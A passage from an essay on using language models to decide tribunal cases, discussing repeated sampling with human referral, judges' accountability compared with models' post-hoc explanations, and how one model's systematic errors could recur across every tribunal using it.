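The measurement is most useful before the decision. A tribunal could run every case 20 times and refer it to a person unless at least 17 runs agree. That would refer about 98 percent of cases in which a party's chance of winning is 60 percent, and about 2 percent of those in which it is 95 percent. At the earlier price, the runs would cost about $9 a case. A person would decide the referred cases, but nobody could say how likely that particular person was to rule for either party.

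Judges also have to answer for inconsistency in ways a model does not. Cooper and colleagues concede that judges differ from one another and that even a single judge can vary between cases. But they argue that the legal system treats unpredictability as a fault to correct, and that officials must come forward, explain their decisions and face questions about them. This view may be too generous to judges, given how poorly people understand their own reasons. Still, a party can ask a judge to explain why two similar cases came out differently, and can appeal if the answer is bad. Asking a language model for an explanation produces another sampled text, which may have little to do with how it reached either verdict.

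When one model replaces many judges, its mistakes also recur in every tribunal that uses it. Cooper and colleagues discuss an argument by Creel and Hellman that an arbitrary decision does the most harm when the same system repeats it everywhere, because it can then shut a person out of many opportunities. If every tribunal in a country used a model that tends to misread claims written in a certain dialect, a claimant who writes that way would be at a disadvantage in all of them, whereas ten different judges would probably not all have the same difficulty. An auditor could find such a pattern more easily in one model than in ten judges, and would have more reason to look for it.
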